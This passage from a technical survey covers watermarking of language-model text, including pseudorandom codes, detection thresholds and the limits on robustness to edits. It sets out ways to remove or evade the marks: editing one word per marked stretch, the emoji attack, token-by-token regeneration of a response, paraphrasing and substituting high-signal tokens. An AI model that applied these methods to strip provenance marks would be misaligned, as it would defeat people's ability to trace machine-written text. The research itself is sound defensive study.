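Suppose the operator keeps the 128-bit key, lowers the threshold to 10 standard deviations and ignores stretches shorter than 500 tokens. For texts of a few thousand tokens, the false positive rate stays below one in a million. A marked stretch must then be about 900 tokens long for the detector to catch it 98 per cent of the time. Each stretch is the seed for the next, so an excerpt must contain two complete stretches in a row. An excerpt that starts at an arbitrary point needs about 2,700 tokens, or some 2,000 words, to guarantee that it contains them. Encoding common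 tokens as shorter binary strings would reduce this length, since nearly certain bits add noise to the score but almost no signal.

The seed must also remain unchanged. If an editor changes one word in it, F returns unrelated numbers and the score of the next stretch falls to the level of unmarked text. An editor who replaced one word in every 900-token stretch would therefore erase the whole mark. The same edits would disrupt only about five of every 900 scores in Aaronson's five-token scheme, though an observer can make its short windows repeat.

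*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) points out that the scheme works on very predictable text, even when the average entropy per token is far below one bit. Schemes based on Christ and Gunn's *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) can survive scattered edits, but they generally need more entropy per token.

A user can also avoid the mark without editing anything if the interface lets them specify how a response begins. They keep only the first token of a response, ask for a new response that starts with that token, keep the next token, and repeat. In Christ and colleagues' scheme, every token then comes from a part of a response that the software samples normally. The method works against any undetectable scheme, because a first token with noticeably altered odds would expose the mark. For an 8,000-token text at GPT-4's 2023 prices, the method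 would have raised the cost from $0.48 to about $960.

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) cites slow generation as the main practical obstacle to using the scheme. The paper proposes a hybrid that borrows one part of the idea and switches off an ordinary watermark wherever the preceding tokens have too little entropy.

### Observers with unlimited computing power

An observer with unlimited computing power can detect the mark by trying every key. Under the right key, the detector flags many responses from the marked model and almost none from the original. By Christ and colleagues' proof, 1,280 responses from each model are enough if the key has 128 bits and every response to a prompt carries the mark. But a computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

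This attack works on any scheme with a short key, a low false positive rate and a noticeable share of marked responses. A guarantee against an observer with unlimited computing power is possible only if the observer sees a limited amount of text relative to the key's length. Christ and colleagues note that their scheme provides this guarantee if a long list of truly random numbers, each used once, replaces the pseudorandom function. The marked and original texts then have identical distributions.

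*LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Abdalla and Vershynin, 2025) gives another scheme of this type. At each position, the key splits the vocabulary into two random halves and favours one of them. The software ranks the tokens in each half by probability and pairs those of equal rank. Within each pair, it moves probability to the token in the favoured half, by an amount equal to the smaller of the two tokens' probabilities.

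Suppose token A has a probability of 0.7 and its partner B has 0.3. If A is in the favoured half, its probability rises to 1 and B's falls to 0. If B is in the favoured half, its probability rises to 0.6 and A's falls to 0.4. Both cases are equally likely, so the average probabilities are still 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The detector checks whether the text contains unusually many favoured tokens.

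This exact guarantee requires a key that grows in proportion to the text. It also makes the watermark fragile, because inserting or deleting one word misaligns all later tokens with the key. Abdalla and Vershynin suggest repeating a shorter key, which would reduce both problems but somewhat lower the quality of the text.

### Users who query repeatedly

Undetectability holds for any feasible number of queries, but Christ and colleagues guarantee detection only for a single response to a fixed prompt. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach show in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* that this guarantee may not extend to users who send several prompts.

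Their counterexample, which Christ and Gunn suggested, is software that runs the detector on every prompt and turns off the watermark if it finds a mark. A prompt written without the key almost never triggers this rule, so the scheme meets the single-prompt definition. But a user can paste a marked answer into the next prompt, ask for a new version and get unmarked text.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Christ and colleagues' watermark can still be detected when a user chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers and combines text from all of them. If the combined text contains one unedited passage with enough surprisal, the detector will find the watermark except with negligible probability.

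The proof relies on seeds being unpredictable. Since they almost never repeat, each response behaves as if it had its own random function. Suppose a user with q queries could evade detection with probability f, despite leaving one such passage intact. An attacker could guess in advance which response the passage would come from, be right with probability 1/q, and so defeat the single-response guarantee with probability about f/q. That probability is negligible, so f must also be negligible for any feasible number of queries.

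### Tracing users who collude

Cohen and colleagues also turn any undetectable scheme that is robust in this sense into one that carries a message. For a message of m bits, the operator creates 2m keys, one for each possible value of each bit. The software writes the response in blocks, each long enough for detection. For each block, it picks a bit of the message at random and marks the block with the key for that bit's value. The decoder tests the text with all 2m keys. A 20-bit number can identify any of a million customers using 40 keys, whereas giving each customer a separate key would require a million tests.

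A text needs about m(ln m + s) blocks to include each of m bits at least once, except with probability e^−s. For 20 bits and a 1 in 1,000 risk of missing any, that is about 200 blocks. At 2,700 tokens per block, as in the example above, the text would need more than half a million tokens. The blocks can come from different responses and appear in any order. A single block is still enough to show that the text is marked.

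The proof requires undetectability because users who could tell which key had marked each block could assemble a text from blocks that all carried the same bit. For schemes that lack undetectability, the guarantee covers only texts that include nearly all the blocks the user ever received.

Several users may also mix their responses to hide who wrote the text. Suppose one user has the codeword 0110 and another has 0011. They can choose which of their blocks to include, but both codewords have a 0 in the first position and a 1 in the third, so any bits the decoder recovers there will have those values. A fingerprinting code, originally designed to trace leaked copies of films, uses longer codewords, chosen so that the recovered bits identify at least one colluder and no innocent users. It can't always identify all the colluders, because they might use only one person's text.

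The number of blocks grows slightly faster than the square of the number of colluders, but only logarithmically with the number of customers. The constants are large. For a million customers and two colluders, one standard code has about 5,500 bits for each unit of the security parameter, and the text needs at least one block for every bit. Tracing takes time proportional to the number of customers, because the decoder compares the recovered bits with each codeword.

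## Codes that look random and survive edits

An editor can erase the seed-based mark by changing one word in every marked stretch. Engineers who send data over noisy lines add redundancy so that the receiver can recover the message even if some bits arrive wrong. The simplest error-correcting code sends every bit three times, so 010 becomes 000111000, and the receiver takes a majority vote. This code would make a poor watermark because anyone can see the repetition.

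In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn constructed codes whose codewords no efficient observer without the key can tell from fresh random strings, however many the observer collects. A decoder with the key detects a codeword even after a stated class of errors, and it almost never accepts a string written without the key.

Christ and Gunn point out that hash-based watermarks are only a weak code of this kind, because windows short enough to survive frequent errors also repeat often enough for an observer to notice.

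*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) argues that any undetectable watermark that survives errors contains a pseudorandom code. Suppose a model, when asked for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange", answers with fair coin tosses. The watermarked model's sequences must also look like coin tosses, but the detector can still identify them after errors. The watermarked model with this prompt is therefore an encoder for a pseudorandom code. Whether a watermark can be both undetectable and robust to a class of edits thus depends on whether such codes exist for that class.

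### Sparse parity checks

Suppose the key contains a parity check, a rule such as "bits 3, 8 and 14 of every codeword add up to an even number." A random string satisfies it half the time, so one check is weak evidence, but thousands of checks separate codewords from random strings. Out of 10,000 checks, a random string satisfies about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, while an error-free codeword satisfies all of them.

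Errors break some of the checks. If each bit flips with probability p, a check on t bits still holds with probability

(1 + (1 − 2p)^t) / 2

The derivation assigns +1 to an unchanged bit and −1 to a flipped one, so each bit averages 1 − 2p. The check still holds if an even number of its t bits flipped, so the product of their values is +1 if the check holds and −1 if it fails. Averages of independent numbers multiply, so the product averages (1 − 2p)^t. That average also equals the chance that the check holds minus the chance that it fails. The formula follows because the two chances add up to one.

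With one bit in ten flipped, a check on three bits holds 75.6 per cent of the time and a check on ten bits holds 55.4 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 checks on ten bits each, about 537 more hold than the 5,000 expected by chance, an excess of nearly 11 standard deviations. With three bits in ten flipped, a ten-bit check holds 50.005 per cent of the time, and an excess of five standard deviations would take 2.3 billion checks. The checks therefore have to be sparse, with each involving only a few positions.

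Christ and Gunn's detector accepts a string if the share of satisfied checks exceeds one half by at least r^(−1/4), where r is the number of checks. For 10,000 checks, the threshold is 60 per cent. At an error rate of 10 per cent, each check can cover up to seven bits and the string can still reach this threshold. The original formula for this limit gave eleven bits because of an error that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) corrected in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*.

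The encoder also flips every codeword's bits wherever a fixed random string has a 1, and the detector reverses the flips before counting. This ensures that any text written without the key satisfies each check with probability one half, however repetitive the text is. Otherwise, a string of zeros would satisfy every check under every key.

### Why observers can't find the checks

To make codewords, the operator first picks the secret checks, then random strings that satisfy all of them. For each codeword, the software chooses a random subset of these strings and adds them bit by bit, writing 1 where the number of ones is odd and 0 where it is even. The sum also satisfies every check, because even numbers add to even numbers. Finally, the software flips a small share of the bits at random.

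Without these flips, linear algebra would expose the code. With 200 building strings, almost every codeword after the first 200 or so would be a sum of earlier ones. An observer could also work out checks that every codeword satisfies, though these would typically involve about 100 positions. If the software flips 10 per cent of the bits, the probability that a check on 100 positions holds is only one ten-billionth above one half. The key holder's checks involve far fewer positions, so they remain useful under the same noise.

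The learning-parity-with-noise (LPN) assumption concerns an observer who receives a random set of building strings and the sum of an unknown subset of them, with a fixed share of the sum's bits flipped. It states that no efficient observer can tell this noisy sum from a random string. Since the observer already knows the building strings, the operator can publish them. Anyone could then write codewords, but recognising them would still require knowing the sparse checks.

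LPN applies to building strings that are truly random, whereas Christ and Gunn's satisfy hidden checks. Their proof has two ways to close this gap:

- It can assume that nobody can efficiently tell random building strings from ones with a hidden sparse check. This is the planted XOR assumption.
- It can use so few building strings, roughly the square of the logarithm of the codeword's length, that the hidden checks leave no statistical trace. The attacker then has fewer subsets to try, so LPN has to resist attackers whose running time grows as fast as 2^√n, where n is the size of the LPN problem.

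An anonymous reviewer noticed that the planted XOR assumption was false for the parameters in an early version of the paper. Christ and Gunn changed the parameters and kept their results, and the proof that relies on LPN alone did not need the change.

Checks that involve more positions are harder to find, but noise destroys them faster. A codeword of 18,432 bits has only about a trillion possible three-bit checks, few enough for a computer to try them all. Christ and Gunn let t, the number of positions in each check, grow in proportion to the logarithm of the codeword's length, the fastest growth that still lets the detector tolerate a fixed share of errors.

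### Steering the text with a codeword

To mark a response, the software generates a new codeword and uses its bits in place of the random numbers it would otherwise draw. As in the seed-based scheme, each token has a binary code, and the model gives the probability of each bit. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 0.3 probability of being 1. If the codeword has a 0 at this position, the software writes 0. If the codeword has a 1, the software writes 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Codeword bits look like fair coin tosses, so the text still has a 1 at this position 30 per cent of the time.

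The codeword is the only difference between the marked model and the original, so the mark is undetectable if the code is pseudorandom. Each response gets its own codeword, so attackers have no repeated keyed numbers to exploit. A long response can contain several codewords in a row, and the detector needs to recognise only one.

The detector treats the text as a damaged codeword. In the example, the text always matches the codeword where the codeword has a 0 and matches 60 per cent of the time where it has a 1, or 80 per cent of the time overall. Keeping to the model's probabilities has therefore flipped one bit in five before anyone edits the text. In general, if the less likely value of a bit has probability q, the bit matches the codeword with probability 1/2 + q. If the model gives one value probability 1, q is 0 and the bit matches only by chance.

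In the formula for parity checks, 1 − 2p is the correlation between the text and the codeword. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when bits match only by chance. Sampling at odds of 70 to 30 reduces it to 0.6, and editing that then flips one bit in ten multiplies it by 0.8. The table shows how many checks would put the average marked text five standard deviations above unmarked text, ignoring the noise the encoder adds.

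| Odds of each bit | Bits an editor flips | Bits that match the codeword | Three-bit checks needed | Ten-bit checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 10% | 90% | about 95 | about 2,200 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | none | 80% | about 540 | about 680,000 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 10% | 74% | about 2,000 | about 59 million |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | none | 60% | about 390,000 | about 2.4 quadrillion |

Christ and Gunn's code has about as many checks as bits, so these numbers are also approximate lengths in bits. Real text is closer to the bottom row than to the top. At 2.4 bits of entropy per token and 17 bits in each token's code, a bit of the code has 0.14 bits of entropy on average. A bit's correlation is never greater than its entropy, so the average correlation is at most 0.14. Even with three-bit checks, the text would have to be at least 190,000 tokens long.

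Wang, Wang and colleagues tried the scheme on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with responses of 1,024 tokens and codewords of 18,432 bits. With three-bit checks, Christ and Gunn's threshold requires about 78 per cent of the bits to match. The detector did not find the mark at temperatures of 1.0 or 1.2. At 1.4, it found the mark in 60 per cent of responses, but the text often mixed languages. It succeeded more often at 1.6 and 1.8, but the text was almost unreadable. Lowering the threshold to five standard deviations would have helped only a little, since it would still require 67 per cent of the bits to match.

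The same codes can carry a message. Christ and Gunn encode a short random seed with a pseudorandom code, then stretch the seed into a long pseudorandom string that masks a message encoded with an ordinary error-correcting code. For long messages, the encoded seed adds almost nothing to the length. The construction also gave the first provably secure steganography scheme that tolerates errors and doesn't need the counter or conversation history that Hopper and colleagues' schemes rely on.

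### One codeword bit per token

Encoding each token in 17 bits wastes most of the codeword on bits that the model's probabilities already determine. Christ and Gunn suggest giving common tokens shorter bit strings and using only the first bit of each string, but that bit is random enough only if the model produces tokens at frequencies similar to those on which the code is based.

Mazor and colleagues instead use a secret hash function to assign 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary. For each position, the software draws two candidate tokens from the model. If their hashes differ, it writes the candidate whose hash equals the codeword bit. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random. The codeword bit looks like a fair coin toss, so every token keeps its original probability.

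Suppose the model chooses between two words at even odds. As in Hopper and colleagues' simplest scheme, the chance of getting the intended bit is one half plus a quarter of the probability that the two draws differ. Here the chance is 5/8, and it is at least as high for any token with a surprisal of one bit or more, whatever the vocabulary size.

Hashing greatly reduces the number of tokens needed for detection with the two-word source from the section on capacity, where every token is a choice between two random words. With 17-bit codes, only one bit in 17 carries any signal, and three-bit checks would need about 36 million tokens to reach five standard deviations. With hashing, the correlation is 0.25 at every token, and the checks need only about 103,000 tokens. Aaronson's score needs about 180 tokens when the two words are equally likely, but that scheme is not undetectable.

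Mazor and colleagues prove that their watermark survives random substitutions of almost half the tokens. The proof holds for any long enough passage in which a constant fraction of the tokens have one bit of surprisal each. In their model, the editor decides in advance how to replace each word, for instance with a synonym or a black bar, and then makes replacements at random positions. The model does not cover an editor who chooses words to suit the context.

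Every token in a codeword must use the same hash function. If each token had its own function, deleting one word would pair all later tokens with the wrong functions. But sharing a function can make errors occur together. If the model keeps choosing between the same two words, half of all hash functions give both words the same bit, and any of those functions would ruin the entire codeword. The software therefore picks a new function for each codeword, and the detector needs only one codeword to survive.

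### Insertions and deletions

A parity check depends on the positions of bits, so deleting one bit near the start of a codeword shifts every later bit and breaks nearly every check. Christ and Gunn deal with this by replacing each codeword bit with a long block of random bits whose majority value matches that bit. A random block of 10,000 bits typically has about 100 more of one value than of the other. If an editor deletes bits at random, the decoder can cut the remaining text into equal pieces and take the majority in each. The pieces line up only roughly with the original blocks, but their majorities are right more often than not, and the parity checks tolerate the errors.

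This protection requires much longer text. Random deletions make the block boundaries drift, so each block must be much longer than the number of blocks. A codeword of 10,000 bits would need well over 100 million bits of text. The method also assumes that deletions are spread evenly and that the model's own preferences act like independent random errors. Mazor and colleagues need a similar assumption for deletions, which they call a "natural" prompt. They concede that this assumption is unrealistic for most language because words depend on one another and vary in entropy.

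The "emoji attack" violates this assumption. A user asks for an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. Each emoji used up part of the codeword without carrying any signal, because the prompt required it. Christ and Gunn say that hash-based schemes are easy to adapt when the emojis are in regular positions, but that they don't know how to protect these schemes when the positions are random.

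In 2024, Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra found a code that withstands edits even when an adversary chooses where to make them. As Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, it uses a large alphabet so that each symbol can record a position in an underlying binary code. Deleting one symbol then doesn't change the positions recorded by the others. But the large alphabet requires text with far more entropy. With 1,000 symbols, a token would need about ten bits of entropy to follow the codeword closely, and the alphabet has to grow as the key is made more secure.

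In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) achieved robustness to such edits with a binary alphabet. They start from Reed–Solomon codes, in which a codeword lists the values of a polynomial at many points. For example, the polynomial 2 + 3x gives 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If one value is wrong, the other four still lie on a line and reveal the error. The encoder uses the key to shuffle the positions and, separately at each position, the possible values, then replaces some values with random ones. They conjecture that the results look random without the key (the permuted codes conjecture).

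The resulting watermark tolerates a constant rate of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if the editor knows the key and has unlimited computing power. But the guaranteed rate is low. It is proportional to α⁷, up to logarithmic factors, where α is the entropy per token, so halving the entropy reduces the rate about 128-fold. Mazor and colleagues combined this code with their hashing method. Their version tolerates a rate of about δ⁴, up to constants and logarithmic factors, if a fraction δ of tokens each have one bit of surprisal.

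The permuted code works only with a secret encoding key. Huang, Li and colleagues constructed the first binary code for adversarial edits whose encoding key can be public. A random mapping turns edits into substitutions, which an existing pseudorandom code corrects. However, k edits can become about k² substitutions. Their code tolerates only a sublinear number of edits, such as n^0.9 for a codeword of n bits. At that exponent, ignoring constants, the tolerated share would fall from 40 per cent at 10,000 bits to 25 per cent at a million, and it approaches zero as codewords get longer.

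### Editors who have seen other codewords

Christ and Gunn proved that their code is robust to errors chosen without knowledge of earlier codewords, but a real user can collect many marked responses before editing one. Alrabiah and colleagues proved that a slightly modified version withstands such users, even if they hold the public encoding key. The decoder can still detect a codeword after an adversary substitutes any fixed share of its bits below one half, and it can recover a one-bit message if that fixed share is below one quarter. They also showed how to protect a code against an attacker who can query the detector. None of these results covers insertions or deletions.

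| Scheme | Edits tolerated | Entropy needed | Alphabet | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | Random substitutions in under half the bits; random deletions if the text is varied enough | A constant amount per bit of each token's code | Binary | LPN against 2^√n-time attackers, or LPN and planted XOR |
| Golowich and Moitra | Adversarial insertions, deletions and substitutions, at a high rate | Grows with the security level | Large | Pseudorandom functions that each read only a few input bits |
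| Alrabiah and colleagues | Adversarial substitutions in under half the bits, or a quarter if the code carries a message | As for Christ and Gunn's | Binary | As for Christ and Gunn's |
| Christ, Golowich and colleagues | Adversarial insertions, deletions and substitutions, at a low constant rate | Constant per token by their account; by Mazor and colleagues', it grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary | Binary | Permuted codes conjecture |
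| Mazor and colleagues, main scheme | Random substitutions in under half the tokens; random deletions for "natural" prompts | One bit in a constant share of tokens | Binary code, any vocabulary | LPN against 2^√n-time attackers |
| Mazor and colleagues, edit version | Adversarial insertions, deletions and substitutions, at a low constant rate | One bit in a constant share of tokens across the whole text | Binary code, any vocabulary | Permuted codes conjecture |

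### How far to trust the assumptions

The seed-based scheme needs only one-way functions, while all the schemes in the table rest on more specific assumptions. Two papers from 2025 explain why. Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025) prove in *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* that almost no generic cryptographic tool can yield a pseudorandom code that tolerates a constant rate of random errors if the construction treats the tool as a black box, meaning it can give the tool inputs and read its outputs but can't use its inner workings.

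A black box helps only if the encoder and the decoder give it the same input, and the decoder has to derive its input from the damaged codeword. Garg and colleagues show that constant noise scatters codewords so widely that the decoder almost never derives an input the encoder used. The exceptions are inputs so common that the operator could store the box's outputs for them in the key. The code can therefore do without the box, but it would then have to look random even to observers with unlimited computing power, which is impossible for a code with a short key and many codewords.

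The result does not rule out codes for low error rates. In a construction by Ghentiyala and Guruswami that Garg and colleagues describe, the codeword consists of many blocks, each with a random string followed by a keyed function of that string. The decoder looks for one undamaged block. With 128-bit blocks, 28 per cent survive when one bit in 100 is wrong, but only about one in 720,000 when one bit in ten is. Shorter blocks would survive more often, but their random strings would repeat, which an observer would notice.

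*Separating Pseudorandom Codes from Local Oracles* (Döttling, Müller and Rajasree, 2025) reached a similar result for binary codes and a narrower set of tools. It also found that one-way functions are enough for codes with large alphabets, even at high error rates. The difficulty therefore comes from combining a constant error rate with a small alphabet, as ordinary text requires.

Codes built on LPN, one of the best-known assumptions in theoretical cryptography, have checks that can involve only about log n positions. An attacker can therefore find a check by searching roughly n^(log n) possibilities. This number grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than the exponential number of steps needed to search for an ordinary key. Christ, Golowich and colleagues note that every earlier pseudorandom code was open to such a search, and prove that the same is true of a broad class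 of similar designs.

Permuted codes could be much harder to break because they have no small hidden pattern to search for, but their security depends on a new conjecture. That conjecture follows from the older permuted puzzles conjecture, which cryptographers had used for private database searches. Christ, Golowich and colleagues also prove that a small number of permuted codewords are statistically almost random when the alphabet is small. The proof does not cover their edit-robust scheme, which uses Reed–Solomon codes with large alphabets. The conjecture seems fragile, since dropping the position shuffle, the value shuffles or the noise makes it false for some codes.

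### Security at realistic lengths

The proofs are asymptotic. They show that an attacker's chances become negligible as codewords get longer, but not how long a codeword has to be. Wang, Wang and colleagues calculated the security of Christ and Gunn's code in bits, where each additional bit doubles the attacker's work and 128 is the usual target. For codewords of up to 2¹⁷ bits, which they consider generous for a response of 4,096 tokens, they put the security at no more than about 75 bits. With some parameters, an attacker could detect the mark with only about four million operations.

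Reaching 128 bits would take a codeword of more than 2²⁴ bits, or about 17 million. A response of 32,768 tokens, the longest considered, provides only about a million. These estimates assume that the attacker has the public encoding key. An operator who is the only one writing marked text could keep that key secret, which would remove the starting point of these attacks. Secrecy would not make the mark easier to detect in low-entropy text.

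Hashing tokens removes much of the waste, but the code is still impractical for ordinary responses. With one bit of entropy per token and three-bit checks, the average excess is half a standard deviation in 1,024 tokens and 2.8 standard deviations in 32,768 tokens. Three-bit checks are also the easiest to find, and longer ones would weaken the signal further.

### Bounded edits and free paraphrase

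The theorems define the size of an edit as the number of symbols inserted, deleted or replaced. A paraphraser tries to keep the meaning but may change almost every word. For example, "The committee met on Tuesday to discuss the budget" could become "Budget talks took place at Tuesday's meeting". A reader would call this a light rewrite, but hardly any token is still in its original place.

If a paraphraser replaces 90 per cent of the tokens without regard to the codeword and leaves the rest in place, the text's correlation with the codeword falls to a tenth of its previous value. The excess of satisfied three-bit checks therefore falls to a thousandth, and detection requires a million times as much text.

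Reordering sentences also takes many edits. Moving a 20-token sentence counts as 20 deletions and 20 insertions. If the omitted constants and logarithmic factors were equal to one, the α⁷ guarantee of Christ, Golowich and colleagues would allow one edit per 128 tokens at α = 1/2. Moving that one sentence would then use all the edits allowed in 5,120 tokens.

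## How much editing any mark can withstand

Better codes might tolerate more edits than today's pseudorandom codes, but Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) prove a limit that applies to every code in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*. Their proof considers an attacker who knows nothing about the key and replaces every symbol at random.

### Replacing every symbol

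Suppose a codeword consists of n symbols from an alphabet of q letters. The attacker replaces each symbol with a letter drawn at random from the whole alphabet. The new letter happens to equal the old one with probability 1/q, so on average the attacker changes a fraction

1 − 1/q

of the symbols. What remains is a fresh random string that contains no information about the codeword or the key.

Replacing every symbol of a codeword with one chosen uniformly at random from an alphabet of q symbols produces a string that is independent of the key, so the detector flags it with probability at most α, its false positive rate. In a long codeword, this replacement almost never changes more than a fraction slightly above 1 − 1/q of the symbols. A detector that could recognize codewords after that many changes would therefore have to flag nearly every scrambled string, so α could not be low.

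The proof makes no assumption about anyone's computing power. Even a detector that wrongly flags half of all strings misses about half of the scrambled codewords. The proof also applies to watermarks, because anyone can fix a prompt and treat the marked model's responses as codewords. Knowing the prompt does not help the detector.

A binary code can tolerate changes to at most 50 per cent of its bits. Francati and colleagues show that no lower limit holds for all codes, using a code whose key and only codeword are the same random string. If the string has 10,000 bits, one written without the key differs from it in 5,000 places on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A detector that accepts up to 4,700 differences almost never flags such a string, but it still recognises the codeword after any changes to 47 per cent of its bits. This code would make a useless watermark because every response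 would be the same. But Christ and Gunn's codes, which hide their codewords, also tolerate random errors in almost half the bits.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit is 99.998 per cent. This seems to suggest that a watermark could survive the replacement of nearly every word.

### When only two words make sense

Mazor and colleagues give an example where the limit is far lower. A user asks a model for 200 words, each "Zero" or "One" with equal odds. The vocabulary still has 50,000 tokens, but the model uses only two of them.

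An editor can build a target sequence by tossing a coin for each token, then change the model's 200-token text to match it. At least half the time, the target differs from the original text in no more than 100 places. The target is independent of the key, so the detector must almost always reject it. Therefore no scheme can be guaranteed to survive changes to half the tokens, whatever the vocabulary size.

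The limit for text depends on how many words are plausible at each position. Golowich and Moitra's code tolerates edits to almost all of its symbols because its alphabet is large and the text has enough entropy to use it. With one bit of entropy per token, no scheme can tolerate edits to more than half of the tokens, and Mazor and colleagues' scheme comes close to this limit for random substitutions.

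Less balanced choices lower the limit further. If tokens are independent and an editor redraws each one with the model's own probabilities pᵢ, the share of tokens that change is 1 − Σ pᵢ² on average. This share is 42 per cent for odds of 70 to 30, but only 2 per cent for odds of 99 to 1. The redrawn text comes from the same model, so it is as good as the original, and it carries no mark. But in ordinary prose, replacing one token changes the odds of the tokens after it, so an editor can't redraw each token separately.

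### A picture that loses its mark when cropped

Francati and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could reach the 50 per cent limit on a watermark that Gunn, Zhao and Song designed for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The generator starts from a grid of 16,384 random numbers, called latents, and the watermark sets their signs according to a pseudorandom codeword. The detector estimates the latents from the finished picture and gets about 90 per cent of the signs right if the picture is unedited.

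Noise, blur and colour changes never raised the error rate above 26 per cent. Heavy JPEG compression, which visibly damaged the picture, raised it to 32 per cent, but the watermark was still detectable. Francati and colleagues then cut 15 pixels from each side of a 512-pixel-wide picture and stretched it back to its original size. The picture looked almost the same, but in more than 1,000 trials the error rates clustered near 50 per cent and the decoder never recovered the codeword.

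In one example, 48.07 per cent of the signs had flipped. That is about 316 fewer than the 8,192 expected by chance, a difference of nearly five standard deviations, so a faint correlation with the codeword remained. The decoder could not use this correlation because it did not have the codeword in advance.

Text has no direct equivalent of this attack. The detector reads the tokens directly instead of estimating hidden numbers from them, so flipping half the symbols in a text with a two-word vocabulary visibly changes half the words. Cropping and stretching also differ from random replacement because they move the picture relative to the grid. The closest edit to a text is inserting a word near the beginning, which shifts every later token. A detector can correct a single shift by trying different starting points. Users can also ask for a picture with a frame and then crop the frame off,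 which resembles the emoji attack on text.

### How evidence shrinks as edits accumulate

Detection requires much more text even when editing is well below these limits. In *Catch-22*, Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay (2026) model editing as noise, measure the available evidence as KL divergence, and prove that a watermark's detection power shrinks quadratically under edits.

A simple calculation shows how a quadratic law can arise. Suppose a mark raises the share of green tokens from 50 to 60 per cent, and an editor replaces a random 30 per cent of the tokens with words chosen without regard to colour. The excess of green tokens falls from 10 to 7 percentage points. For a small excess s, the divergence per token is about 2s², so it falls to 0.7², or 49 per cent, of its original value. The detector therefore needs about twice as much text, and at the error rates used earlier the minimum rises from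 about 600 tokens to about 1,230.

This calculation assumes that each token's colour depends only on the key and the token itself. If the keyed numbers also depend on the three preceding tokens, only 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, of the scores survive. The budget falls to the square of that, 5.8 per cent, and the detector needs about 17 times as much text. In general, for a replacement rate e and a window of h earlier tokens, the required text grows by a factor of (1 − e)^(−2(h+1)):

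| Tokens replaced | No earlier tokens | One earlier token | Three earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 30% | 2 times | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) compared a watermark with two-token contexts to a rival with one-token contexts. After 20 per cent of the tokens were randomly substituted, the first scheme's detection rate was 6.7 percentage points lower. Changing one token disturbed three scores in the first scheme and two in the second.

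The squared factor is an approximation for weak signals. If the key fully determines each choice between two equally likely words and an editor redraws 30 per cent of those choices by coin toss, 39 per cent of the evidence remains, rather than the 49 per cent the approximation gives.

Ye (2026) proves in *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* that substitutions can also do more harm than the table shows. In Aaronson's scheme, the model uses keyed numbers to choose each token. If an editor replaces a token but leaves the preceding ones unchanged, the detector looks up the number for a token the model rejected. Rejected tokens tend to have low numbers, so the edited position looks less marked than human writing.

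When two words are equally likely, the one the watermark picks scores 1.5 on average and the other scores 0.5, while a word in unmarked text averages 1. Swapping 30 per cent of the words for the other likely word therefore reduces the average excess from 0.5 to 0.2, even if the keyed numbers don't depend on earlier tokens. The detector then needs about six times as much text, compared with twice as much if the replacements scored like unmarked text. If the keyed numbers depend on the previous three tokens, it needs about 53 times as much, compared with 17. The difference is smaller if the editor chooses words that the model considered unlikely, because they score almost like unmarked text.

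Ye also studies how operators can estimate what share of a collection of documents came from their model. If users may edit without limit, it is impossible to rule out that the model wrote all of them, because a heavily edited document looks just like a human one. An upper bound requires an assumption about how much of the watermark signal survived. In tests with edited text from two small models, where 20 per cent of the documents were watermarked, Ye's method put the share between about 14 and 38 per cent.

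### Finding the tokens that survived

*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) also finds a quadratic loss. It models edited text as a mixture of tokens that carry a signal and tokens that are noise. As the length n grows, the share of tokens with a signal shrinks as n^(−a), and the total probability of all tokens except the likeliest shrinks as n^(−b). For Aaronson's scheme, the best possible test separates marked from unmarked text if 2a + b is below 1, and no test can do so if it is above 1. The a is multiplied by 2 because the evidence falls with the square of the share of tokens that still carry a signal.

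Detectors that add up scores do worse, reaching at best the boundary a + b = 1/2. In a text of 10,000 tokens where the most likely token always has a probability of 99 per cent, b is 1/2. Ignoring constants, the best test would work until only about 10 per cent of the tokens carried a signal, whereas a detector that adds up scores would be at its limit before any editing.

Li and colleagues designed a test that reaches the better boundary without needing the edit rate or the model's probabilities. It compares the distribution of scores with the one expected in unmarked text and finds where they differ most. This way, it can detect a small group of high scores even if noise hides it in the total. The test ignores the most extreme scores because they would make it unstable.

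They also tested Aaronson's original detector against light editing, using 400-token responses from OPT-1.3B at a temperature of 0.3 and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The detector caught 87.8 per cent of unedited responses. Replacing a random 5 per cent of the tokens with synonyms reduced this to 64.7 per cent, and replacing the 5 per cent that carried the strongest signals reduced it to 30.2 per cent. An attacker needs the key to find exactly those tokens, but one with a similar model could rewrite the least predictable words, which tend to carry the most evidence.

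### Does robustness make a mark visible?

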